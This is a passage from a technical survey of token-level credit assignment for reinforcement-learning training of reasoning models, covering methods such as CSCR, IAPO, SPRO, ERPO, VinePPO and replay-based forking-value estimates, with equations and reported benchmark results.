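$$V\,\frac{h(x \mid s, 1)}{\pi(x \mid s)} + (1 - V)\,\frac{h(x \mid s, 0)}{\pi(x \mid s)} = 1$$

If success makes a token more probable in hindsight, failure must make it less probable. The logarithms of the two ratios therefore have opposite signs unless both are zero.

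He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, ran essentially this check on 400 responses to 100 mathematics problems. They rescored each response under two prompts. One stated that a verifier had found the final answer correct and described the reasoning as flawless, and the other stated that the answer was wrong and described the reasoning as incoherent. More than 80% of tokens hardly changed in probability under either prompt. Among tokens whose log probability shifted by more than 0.05 under both prompts, 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction both times.

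Most of these shifts therefore can't be even approximate hindsight ratios. The prompts were deliberately extreme, but three other prompt pairs led to the same conclusions, including one that affirmed or denied the known answer.

The largest shifts were on words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators barely changed. He, Wu and Wang conclude that the shifts measure how sensitive a token is to the prompt, and that the sensitive tokens are mostly replaceable wording. The second conclusion is less certain, because a digit that follows almost automatically from the text has little room to shift even if it matters to the answer, and a "Wait" can lead to a correction.

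Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), gives sensitive tokens less credit, whereas most methods give more to the tokens that their proxy singles out. Let $s_t$ be the larger of the two shifts in absolute size. The weight is 1 below the threshold of 0.05, and above it

$$w_t = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s_t - 0.05)}\right)$$

The trainer then divides each token's weight by the response's average weight. Before that division, every weight is at least 0.8. Given the shares of sensitive tokens in the 400 responses, the division would raise the weight of the other tokens by less than 4%.

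Even so, CSCR raised the avg@32 score on AIME 2025 from GRPO's 36.7 to 43.6 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 65.0 to 68.3 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Mildly reducing the weight of sensitive tokens worked best, but mildly increasing it also improved on GRPO, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on treating these tokens as unimportant. Reducing their weight by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse.

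In another test, He, Wu and Wang put the correct answer in the prompt, as OPPO does, and used the direction of the resulting probability shift to set the sign of the update, but only where the shift was large. This reversed the sign for 1.5% to 5% of tokens, and every run collapsed within about 30 updates. The models ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but".

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a value function whose prompt contains other responses to the same problem, each with its reward. These examples show what earns a reward and how the current policy tends to reason. The value function learns to predict success from them, so the method doesn't have to treat a shift in a token's probability as evidence of success.

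### IAPO: information about the final answer

Information-Aware Policy Optimization (*IAPO*, He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each token reduces the model's uncertainty about its answer. After every token, the trainer appends a short instruction that makes the model answer immediately, and records the entropy of the resulting answer distribution. A token's score is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The trainer keeps the amount of computation manageable by reusing stored results for the prefix and processing positions in batches.

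The trainer standardises these scores within the response and adds a multiple of them to the response advantage. To control exploration, it also adds a term based on the token's probability. This term is positive in correct responses and negative in wrong ones.

The score reflects certainty about the answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the algebra problem with only one possible wrong digit, "factor" shifts an even split between the two digits to 90/10 in favour of the right one, while "expand" shifts it to 90/10 in favour of the wrong one. Both lower the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so both score 0.368. In a failed response, a token that helped commit the model to the wrong answer is penalised less if its standardised score is positive. A forced answer can also fail to reflect a good plan that the model hasn't carried out yet, as happened in the binary-digits problem.

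IAPO is designed mainly to shorten responses, and it does. On grade-school problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 156 to 84 tokens, while pass@32 fell from 98.5% to 98.1%. On MATH-500, the same model's responses averaged 302 tokens with IAPO and 331 with DAPO, and pass@32 was 80.5% and 81.5%, respectively. In a test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, replacing the entropy of the answer with that of the next token lowered accuracy per token, and removing the information term lowered it further. The term therefore seems useful for finding text the model can omit, which is a different task from finding the choices that made an answer right.

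### Log ratios to a reference model as rewards

A third group of methods compares the trained model with a reference model, usually the one from which training started. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best value of this objective obtainable from prefix $s$, and $Q^*(s,x)$ the best value once the model has added $x$. At each prefix, the optimal policy maximises the average of $Q^*(s,x) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The solution is

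$$\pi^*(x \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,x) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives the result on which these methods rely:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)} = Q^*(s,x) - V^*(s)$$

For the optimal policy, the log ratio equals the token's advantage in the penalised problem. A derivation in *2D-DPO* (2024) shows that these advantages sum over a response to the total reward minus the value of the starting state.

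In the algebra problem with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes "factor" 68% of the time. The log ratios in a correct response are 0 for "So", 0.31 for "factor" and 0.07 for the right digit. The contributions of these tokens under the original policy are 0, 0.4 and 0.1, so at the optimum the log ratios are a good guide to the contributions. When multiplied by $\beta$, the log ratios get even closer to the contributions as $\beta$ grows.

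A policy still in training has not reached this optimum. At the first step it is identical to the reference, so every log ratio is 0, although "factor" already contributes 0.4. After that, the log ratios reflect the updates made so far. If the only update came from a response with "factor" and a wrong digit, as in the earlier example, the probabilities of "So" and "factor" have both fallen to 0.76 times their original values. Both log ratios are therefore −0.27, which is wrong for both tokens.

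*From r to Q* (2024) proves that a language model is always optimal for *some* token-level reward. That reward need not be correctness, so the result doesn't solve the problem. For the policy in the last example, the reward would penalise "So" and "factor". We can therefore describe any policy's log ratios as advantages, but only for a reward inferred from the policy itself.

### How PRIME, SPRO and ERPO use these ratios

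PRIME trains a separate reward model to score individual tokens. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which represents the reward of a whole response as the log ratio between the probabilities a trainable model and a reference model assign to it, and fits this ratio to outcome labels. The log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so each token's term gives its reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps updating the reward model from the outcomes of new responses. It adds the token rewards to the outcome reward and uses the other responses in the group as a baseline.

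Each outcome label constrains only the sum over a response's tokens, so how that sum is divided among them depends on how the network generalises from other responses. Surprisingly, adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) object that PRIME needs memory and computation for an additional model.

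Wu and colleagues' own method, SPRO, uses the policy's log ratios instead. (It is unrelated to the step-deletion method of the same name described earlier.) They argue that the policy should provide better token rewards than a separate model because it is itself being trained towards the optimum. SPRO sums the log ratios from the start of the response to the current token, subtracts the average of the same sum over all responses in the group that reach that position, and adds the difference to the GRPO advantage.

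The average effect of this bonus is easy to work out. At a given prefix, the earlier log ratios are fixed and drop out like a baseline, which leaves the current one. Its average push is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(x \mid s)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the gradient of the usual KL penalty, but SPRO adds it instead of subtracting it. At each prefix, the bonus on average moves the policy further from the reference in the direction it has already moved, whether or not that direction was right.

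SPRO nevertheless scored higher than the alternatives in Wu and colleagues' main comparison. It averaged 36.6% over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 33.4% for PRIME and 32.3% for GRPO, and its responses were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's. A variant that rewarded each token with its own log ratio, normalised as in PRIME, fell from 36% accuracy at step 120 to 11% at step 160. Adding up the ratios delayed the collapse until after step 400. Only the version that also compared responses position by position was still improving at step 596.

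Yu, Li and colleagues (2027), in *ERPO*, state plainly that the log ratio measures how the policy has changed and doesn't show whether a token is correct. ERPO standardises the log ratios within ten sections of the response, so that it compares openings with openings and endings with endings. It multiplies the result by a gate that favours uncertain tokens and by the sign of the response advantage, and adds a small multiple to that advantage. (TIDE's deviation score also combines entropy with distance from a reference model.)

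ERPO gives extra credit to tokens whose probability has risen more than usual if the response succeeds, and extra blame if it fails. When success is likely whichever token is chosen, the credit and blame don't cancel. Suppose the model can follow "factor" with either "this" or "it", and the probability of "this" has drifted up while that of "it" has drifted down. Then 90% of the corrections favour "this", although the choice makes no difference to the answer.

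Without the outcome sign, ERPO scored 0% on the one contest tested. In almost half of the groups in the normal runs, all eight responses had the same reward, so the correction was zero. Without the sign, such groups still produce updates, and the final normalisation enlarges them to full strength. Yu and colleagues suggest that this feedback explains the collapse.

Over three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, the complete ERPO method raised the average score on four benchmarks from 13.0% to 13.7%. In single runs, the average rose from 8.2% to 9.7% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 20.5% to 22.2% at 7 billion. These gains come from a small correction, with a standard deviation of 0.03 before the final normalisation, compared with about 1 for the response advantage. In one 3-billion-parameter run without the entropy gate, ERPO scored 12.6%, within 0.1 points of GRPO, so the log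 ratio with the right sign was not enough to produce the gain by itself.

### When training changes only a small adapter

Many researchers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, called an adapter. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, argues that this undermines token weights based on output probabilities. Because the adapter can change the model only slightly, surprisal and entropy mostly reflect the frozen model, and log ratios to the reference stay close to zero.

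When such weak signals are normalised within a response, a small constant included to avoid division by zero may dominate and make all the weights nearly equal. Without that constant, normalising can amplify tiny differences until a few positions that have little to do with the problem receive most of the credit.

Lafuente-Mercado tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the token weights had become concentrated rather than uniform. The test measured the effective share of tokens, $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, where the weights sum to 1. This share is 1 when all weights are equal and 0.05 when a twentieth of the tokens split all the credit equally. It was 0.05 for surprisal, 0.07 for the drop in entropy from one token to the next, and 0.06 for the size of the log ratio to the reference.

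The experiment had no comparison with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the adapter caused this. Next-token entropy is very uneven in fully trained models too. Wang and colleagues measured values below 0.01 nats at half of all positions. A low effective share also doesn't prove that the selected tokens are irrelevant, since contributions may be concentrated in a few tokens. The concern still matters in practice for log ratios, because ERPO also trains through adapters and its standardisation enlarges small differences.

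The proposed replacement, Adapter-Residual Credit Assignment (ARCA), runs the model with and without the adapter and weights each token by the distance between the two final internal states. Its effective share was 0.33. But a large distance shows only that the adapter is active at that position, where it could improve the answer, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

When the model always chose its most likely token, equal weights gave the highest accuracy (62.0%), followed by the entropy drop (60.0%), ARCA (59.0%), the log ratio (56.5%) and surprisal (52.0%). With one training run per method and 200 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two scores has an error of about 5 points. Only the 10-point gap between equal weights and surprisal is twice the error of a difference.

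## Measuring a token's contribution by replaying continuations

The most direct way to measure a token's contribution is to have the model finish the response many times from that point, with and without the token, and compare how often the final answer is right. Because this comparison uses actual outcomes, researchers can use it to check proxies such as entropy and importance ratios. The estimates are noisy, and reducing the noise takes so much computation that hardly anyone replays every token of a response.

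### The procedure and its sampling error

The experimenter cuts the response just before token $y_t$. In one arm, the token stays, the model writes $K$ continuations, and the verifier checks each answer. In the other arm, a replacement takes the token's place. If the experimenter draws a fresh replacement from the policy for each continuation, which is the same as restarting from the shorter prefix, the difference between the two success rates estimates the contribution $\delta_t$. If the replacement is always the same token, the difference estimates the gap between two action values.

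Each continuation either succeeds or fails. With success probabilities $p$ and $q$ in the two arms, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{K}}$$

At 50% success in both arms this is $\sqrt{0.5/K}$. Four continuations per arm give an error of 0.35. With so few, a token that has no effect at all will show an apparent effect of at least 0.5, in one direction or the other, 29% of the time. Getting the error down to 0.02 takes 1,250 continuations per arm. (The error is smaller where the outcome is nearly settled. At 98% success, about 100 per arm are enough.)

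The prefix after one token is also the prefix before the next, so each set of continuations can be used in two comparisons. Even so, a response of 10,000 tokens needs 12.5 million continuations. If each runs for another 5,000 tokens on average, measuring a single response takes 62.5 billion tokens. Even an error of 0.02 is large compared with the typical contribution of 0.005 in the earlier example of a 10,000-token response with even odds. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take 20,000 continuations per arm. Because measurement takes so much compute, even a roughly accurate proxy is attractive.

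### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, brought replay into the policy update. The name comes from the "vine" variant of TRPO, an older algorithm that estimated a state's value by restarting from it. Few reinforcement learning environments allow a restart from the middle of an episode, but restarting from the middle of a text only requires feeding the prefix back into the model.

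VinePPO samples continuations from the start of each reasoning step, not from every token. It estimates the value at each start by averaging the outcomes of nine continuations, then credits every token in a step with the change in value from the start of that step to its end. A ten-step solution therefore needs about 90 extra continuations, and VinePPO doesn't train on them.

With nine continuations, the error in a step's advantage is still 0.24 at even odds. This does limited harm because the errors average to zero however few continuations there are, so the update stays right on average. The shared advantage is even noisier, since it is always 0.5 or −0.5 in this case. With only one continuation per step, the error would be 0.71, worse than the shared advantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried one, three and nine continuations on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. More continuations gave higher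 accuracy, and training converged faster overall even though each update took longer.

On grade-school and competition math problems, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods, with this model and with one of 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But with the small model, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. With the large model, it needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time. These results are from 2024, and the models had first learned from the datasets' written solutions, which are far shorter than a current chain of thought. Longer responses increase the compute needed for each continuation and usually the number of steps.

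Kazemnejad and colleagues also used replay to check PPO's value network. They took the average of 256 continuations as the true value of a prefix, which has an error of at most 0.03. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, so it looked well trained by the standard measure. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. These results can both be true if the network has mainly learned which problems are hard, since knowing a problem's difficulty helps predict outcomes across problems but doesn't help compare two steps in the same solution.

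VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 70% to 90% of steps, compared with at most about 65% for the network. This comparison makes replay look a little more accurate than it is. Nine continuations can only give multiples of one ninth, so if the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, which are both more than 0.05 away. Most of the estimates within 0.05 must have come from prefixes where success was already nearly certain or nearly hopeless.

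### Estimating the forking value

Averaging over many tokens cancels errors in estimated contributions but not in estimated forking values. The forking value squares the differences between action values, so chance differences raise it on average. Suppose "So" and "Thus" each lead to success half the time, and the model writes eight continuations after each. The two measured success rates will usually differ by chance, and the variance calculated from them averages 0.016, although the true forking value is 0. This error is about four times the average forking value that Zhao and colleagues measured for the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens in correct responses.

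Their estimator, from November 2026, removes this bias. At each position it branches on the token the model wrote and the three most probable alternatives, with $J = 8$ continuations per branch. If $S_k$ continuations of branch $k$ succeed, the obvious estimate of $Q_k^2$ is $(S_k/J)^2$, which is too high on average. The estimator instead uses the share of pairs of different continuations in which both succeed:

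$$U_k = \frac{S_k(S_k - 1)}{J(J - 1)}$$

The two continuations in a pair are independent, so $U_k$ averages exactly $Q_k^2$. Writing $\hat Q_k = S_k/J$, and $\omega_k$ for the branch probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, the estimate is

$$\hat\nu = \sum_{k \lt l} \omega_k\,\omega_l\,\big(U_k + U_l - 2\,\hat Q_k\,\hat Q_l\big)$$

If "So" and "Thus" both succeed four times out of eight, the estimate is −0.018. A variance can't be negative, but some estimates of it have to be for their average to be right. An estimate for one position is therefore nearly useless, and Zhao and colleagues report averages over hundreds or thousands of positions with similar entropy rank.

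Four branches don't cover everything the model might write. In correct responses, they account for 90% of the probability on average, but only 69% at the most uncertain positions. In wrong responses, they account for only 48% at the most uncertain positions. The measurement also uses a context of 4,608 tokens, although training allows responses of 20,480, and it counts a continuation that runs out of room as a failure. In wrong responses, about half the positions had at least one such continuation, but these made up only 4% of all continuations.

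Under the variance identity, the forking values along a response add up on average to $V_1(1 - V_1)$, provided they cover the policy's full choice of tokens and the average is over all its responses. The measured totals don't meet these conditions, so they don't have to match. They are 2.4 times that value for correct responses and 3.0 times for wrong ones. Given this mismatch, the four-branch estimates are more reliable for ranking positions by forking value than for measuring how much each position has.

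A second version covers the full distribution. It branches on the most probable tokens, stopping at 90% of the total probability or six tokens, whichever comes first. It then adds two tokens drawn at random from the rest and generates 48 continuations per branch. Zhao and colleagues ran it once on the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, at a small sample of positions in each of 800 responses. The run required 3.58 million continuations and 2.97 billion tokens, and took about six hours on 16 GPUs. Measuring every token of a single 10,000-token response to within 0.02 would require 21 times as many tokens as that entire run.

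### Whether re-feeding the text restores the model

All of these estimates assume that a model given the prefix as a new prompt is in the same state as when it first wrote the prefix. Matteson tested this assumption in June 2026. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache. Recomputing these results from the same text gives slightly different values, because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order changes with the other requests in the batch, and with whether the model reads the tokens all at once or writes them one by one.

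The experiment measured the same tokens in three passes. The first started the continuations from the cache left by the original response. The second repeated the first exactly, to show how much the estimates vary without any deliberate change. For the third, Matteson cleared the cache and fed the text back into the model. All three passes used the same random seeds, so they would have produced identical continuations if there were no rounding differences.

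The tokens came from grade-school problems, at positions where the model's most likely option was less than 2.7 times as probable as its second. Matteson compared the sign of each estimate (positive, negative or zero) with its sign in the first pass, leaving out tokens whose estimate was zero in all three passes. The last two columns of the table cover "critical" tokens, those with an estimated effect of at least 0.5. They show the overlap between the critical tokens from the first pass and those from a later pass, calculated as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

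| Model and continuations per arm | Sign changed, re-fed | Sign changed, repeated | Overlap, re-fed | Overlap, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1, most likely tokens only | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B (trained with GRPO), 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
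| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Re-feeding changed the sign 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating did. Part of this difference arises because Matteson included tokens whose estimate was nonzero only in the re-fed pass. Restricting the comparison to tokens with a nonzero estimate in the first pass reduces the difference to between 7 and 21 points. Repeating alone changed 9% to 23% of signs, even though the two measurements were supposed to be identical.

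Most changes were between zero and a small positive or negative value. With four continuations per arm, the estimate moves in steps of 0.25, so one different answer is enough to cause such a change. The estimate switched between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of cases after re-feeding and 5.9% after repeating.

The differences also showed no clear direction. In the main configuration, re-feeding changed the estimate by −0.011 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.006. Re-feeding therefore has little effect on averages over many tokens, including the updates in methods such as VinePPO. A tiny rounding difference probably changes which token is chosen occasionally, and the continuation after that is in effect a new random draw. Re-feeding would then make an estimate harder to reproduce but no less accurate.

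Choosing individual tokens is much less safe. After re-feeding, the overlap between sets of critical tokens ranged from 0.34 to 0.90, compared with 0.63 to 0.96 for exact repeats. Whenever the two passes disagreed about a token, at least one estimate was within a single step of the cutoff. Such disagreements are expected with so few continuations, because the sampling error is large enough to push many tokens over a cutoff of 0.5. Rerunning with the same seeds reproduces much of that error, so a set that overlaps well with its own repeat may still contain many tokens that don't matter.

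The rounding problem has a fix. Batch-invariant kernels are numerical routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When Matteson reran 395 positions with them, all three passes agreed exactly and the overlap was 1.0. The kernels make generation somewhat slower. Where they are unavailable, Matteson recommends resuming from the stored cache, and in all cases reporting how much a plain repeat changes the estimates. (Matteson develops software for saving such caches, but recommends the kernels first.)

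The study covers one set of easy problems, one version of the generation software and one type of GPU. Matteson never repeated the re-fed pass, so it's unclear how closely two re-fed measurements would agree.

### Cheaper references and what they measure

Several groups avoid replaying continuations by measuring how strongly the final answer depends on parts of the existing response. In outcome-grounded advantage reshaping (OAR), Li and colleagues replace one token with a padding symbol and leave all the later tokens in place. They score the token by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distributions over the final answer before and after the replacement.

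This requires one pass over the text per token. With the passes run in parallel, training took 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO, and it would have taken 18.7 times as long with the passes run one after another. A faster version, which takes 1.4 times as long as GRPO, adds a little random noise to every token's numerical representation and uses gradients to estimate which tokens the answer is most sensitive to.

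Like IAPO's score, this score doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful influence. "Factor" and "expand" would score equally if hiding either word made the two digits equally likely, so the outcome still has to determine the sign of the credit.

In a longer response, the score may not reflect the choice at all. If the text later states the solution, the model can copy it from there, and hiding "factor" hardly changes the answer. In a replay with "expand" in its place, the model would have written a different derivation and perhaps a different solution. Li and colleagues prove that if hiding a token leaves the answer distribution unchanged, the token can't have changed the probability of a correct answer, but this holds only while the rest of the text stays fixed.

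Li and colleagues tested their scores with a form of replay. They took correct responses, replaced one token with the second most probable one, let the model finish by always choosing its most likely token, and checked whether the answer became wrong. A single continuation gives only a yes or no, so a token whose replacement lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60% may appear either decisive or irrelevant. The test also differs from $\delta$ because it uses a fixed alternative and never samples, whereas training does.

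Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, hide whole spans of reasoning and measure how much the probability of the answer drops. On grade-school problems, this ranks calculations above phrases such as "Let me think". The ranking is a sensible measure of what the answer relies on, but not necessarily of what each span contributes. In the tests by Bogdan and colleagues, calculations came first only when the model had to answer at once. Khandoga and colleagues also report that training got worse when they inverted the weights, and conclude that the method captures genuine causal structure. The result shows that the ranking contains useful information, but a ranking that merely separated mathematics from filler might pass the same test.

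A learned critic, such as PPO's value network, is at least trained to predict the right quantity. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared critics with replays on an 8-billion-parameter model. They cut each response at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each point, 5.9 million in total. They then checked whether the critic's predicted value changed in the same direction as the replay estimate between neighbouring points.

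PPO's critic correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than guessing. In one response, the false claim that $x = 0$ is the only solution lowered the measured value by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

The alternative critic in *TPPO* uses the same Bayesian identity as OPPO. It outputs a change in log odds at every token, and the running sum gives the value. When trained with the same loss on responses from the same fixed policy, it predicted the direction of the measured change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. These scores are low partly because the replays are noisy. When a continuation is equally likely to succeed or fail, 128 continuations per point leave a standard error of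 0.06 on each difference, so even a perfect critic would often disagree with the measured direction.

Wang and colleagues also report that the new critic's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's in the later part of training. This is weak evidence of how well the critic assigns credit within a response, because the advantage in that test is the outcome minus the predicted value. Any prediction between 0 and 1 therefore gives a positive advantage after a success and a negative one after a failure, wherever the mistake was. The test of direction is more relevant, but it also measures tenths of a response, so a helpful token and a harmful one in the same tenth can cancel out.

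Another option is to have a judge model label each step of the response. The labels usually reflect whether the step looks correct, so a judge would accept "expand" despite its negative contribution.

| Reference | What it measures | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Change in success rate when the model continues from each option | Many continuations per token |
| Hiding one token (Li and colleagues) | Change in the answer distribution with all later text fixed | One pass per token |
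| Gradients (Li and colleagues) | Estimated sensitivity of the answer to small changes | One backward pass |
| Hiding a span (Khandoga and colleagues) | Drop in the probability of the answer | Extra passes through the same model |
| Learned critic (Wang and colleagues) | Change in predicted success | A second network |
| Judge model | Usually, whether a step looks correct | Running the judge |

### When a comparison identifies a causal effect

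Zhang states two propositions about when such comparisons measure a causal effect. The first is the earlier result that reruns give an unbiased estimate if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same rules afterwards, and if both options are possible in that state and keep their meaning there. Using the same random seeds in both branches can reduce the noise but doesn't change what the comparison estimates.

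For mathematics without tools, replay with batch-invariant kernels meets these conditions, and ordinary re-feeding nearly does. Hiding a token doesn't meet them for $\delta$, because the policy wouldn't write a padding symbol there and the later text stays the same after the change. It measures the effect of hiding the token instead of $\delta$.

Without reruns, one must estimate a token's contribution from recorded responses, and Zhang adds two requirements for doing so. Given the state, the choice of token must be unrelated to how well each option would have turned out, and each option must have had some chance of being chosen. A model that draws its tokens at random meets both requirements for every token it might draw, as in a randomised trial. But a long prefix usually occurs only once in the records, so there is no second outcome to compare. A critic estimates the missing outcome by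 generalising from other prefixes, and only replays can show whether it generalises correctly.

The second proposition is about hidden information. Suppose an environment has a hidden setting, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent always takes the action that matches the setting and always succeeds, but the text it reads is the same in both cases. In the records, neither action ever fails.

Action 1 may work under both settings and action 0 only under its own, in which case action 1 is better by 0.5 on average. It's equally possible that action 0 works under both and action 1 only under its own, in which case action 1 is worse by 0.5. Both possibilities produce the same records, so we can't determine even the sign of the effect from any amount of text, actions and outcomes.

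A replay from the text alone may start from a different situation than the one in which the agent made its choice. This matters little for a mathematics problem, where the prefix contains nearly everything that influences the continuation, but it matters a great deal for agents that use websites, files or other programs. For example, restoring the conversation doesn't restore a deleted file. Of the 42 methods that Zhang audited in full, 19 explicitly address situations in which exact reruns aren't possible.

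## How closely the proxies match measured contributions

Replay takes too much compute for routine training, but running it on a sample of tokens can show whether a proxy picks out the ones that matter. Researchers have made this comparison in several ways, using different measures of what matters. On average, uncertain positions have higher forking values. There is much less evidence that entropy identifies which individual tokens matter, and hardly anyone has tested importance ratios.

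### Forking value by entropy rank

Zhao and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They ranked the tokens of each response by entropy, sampled positions from the whole range, and estimated the forking value at each sampled position by replay. The main figures come from their larger measurement, which used 400 correct and 400 wrong responses by the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows six of the sixteen rank bands, with the consequence κ and the forking values in thousandths.

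| Entropy rank | Fork probability, correct responses | κ, correct responses | Forking value, correct responses (95% interval) | Forking value, wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.87 | 9.45 | 8.21 (6.04 to 10.86) | 1.84 |
| 0.5–1% | 0.80 | 3.20 | 2.55 (1.73 to 3.48) | 0.55 |
| 5–7.5% | 0.56 | 2.56 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.23) | 0.42 |
| 15–20% | 0.28 | 1.47 | 0.41 (0.17 to 0.71) | 0.14 |
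| 30–40% | 0.08 | 7.91 | 0.65 (0.10 to 1.63) | 0.07 |
| 60–80% | 0.004 | 0.36 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.01 |

The fork probability falls roughly exponentially with rank, but the consequence is fairly flat between ranks 2.5% and 20%, where it averages 1.56 thousandths in correct responses. The consequence is about twice as high between 0.5% and 2.5%, and six times as high in the top 0.25%, which is about two tokens per response. Wrong responses follow the same pattern with lower values. Below the top 20%, the estimates are too noisy to establish a trend. For example, the estimate for the 30–40% band is 7.91, with an interval from 1.26 to 19.31.

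The square root of the forking value gives the typical size of a contribution. This is about nine percentage points for the top 0.25% of tokens in correct responses and two points for tokens ranked between 15% and 20%.

The top 20% of tokens hold 62% of the forking value in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones. A mask that kept only the top 20% of tokens in each correct response would exclude the other 38%, although more than half of that comes from the noisy 30–40% band.

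Entropy is a worse guide for comparing tokens from different responses. In the four-branch measurement, the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens had an average entropy of 2.49 nats in correct responses and 3.65 nats in wrong ones. But their forking values were higher in correct responses, at 0.00393 compared with 0.00107 in wrong ones. Ranking tokens by entropy across a whole batch would therefore favour those with the lower forking value. One likely reason is that the model often has little chance of success left in a wrong response, which limits the forking value however uncertain the model is.

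Zhao and colleagues also calculated how well several weighting rules match the measured profile. For each rule, they treated the weights and the forking values in the sixteen bands as two vectors and squared the cosine of the angle between them. A rule whose weights were exactly proportional to the forking values would score 1.

| Weights | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.21 | 0.16 |
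| Top 0.25% only | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Top 20% of each response | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| CreditFilter | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| CreditFilter, top 0.25% tripled | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reversed ranking | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In correct responses, the same calculation with the published band averages gives the fork probability a score of about 0.65. CreditFilter's exponential curve therefore scores nearly as well as the fork probability it approximates. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from the few most uncertain tokens, where the consequence is also unusually high. The scores are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.69 for CreditFilter in correct responses.

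### What the averages hide

These scores compare averages for each band, so they don't show how much individual tokens within a band differ. The top band's average of 8.21 thousandths could come from every token having a small effect, or from one token in thirty being an even choice between certain success and certain failure, with a forking value of 0.25, while the other 29 have no effect.

Training would differ greatly depending on how forking value is distributed among the tokens in a band. If a thirtieth of the tokens in every band held all of that band's forking value, CreditFilter's score of 0.61 for band averages would correspond to only about 0.02 for single tokens. The actual single-token score is unknown because replay estimates for individual positions are too noisy.

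Zhao and colleagues used a regression to test whether a token's rank within its response helped predict its contribution after accounting for its entropy. The regression covered 10,925 positions where they had estimated the contribution of the token the model wrote. In correct responses, tokens in the top 0.25% had contributions 0.040 higher than tokens outside the top 30% with the same entropy (95% interval 0.026 to 0.053). The difference was 0.006 for ranks between 0.25% and 2.5%, and close to zero for lower ranks. In wrong responses, the difference for the top 0.25% was −0.0045, with an interval that includes zero. Ranking tokens within a response therefore adds information beyond entropy mainly for the few most uncertain tokens in correct responses.

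The match between fork probability and forking value is also less certain for other models. Zhao and colleagues tested seven more, with 120 responses each, or 60 for the largest. Fork probability declined exponentially in all seven, but the researchers could measure the decline in forking value only roughly. In Qwen3-14B-Base, forking value averaged 0.79 thousandths in the most uncertain tenth of tokens and 0.04 in the next three tenths. In the post-trained Qwen3-8B, the two averages were about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34. For Qwen3-4B, the curve fitted to forking value didn't decline.

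### Labels for pivotal tokens

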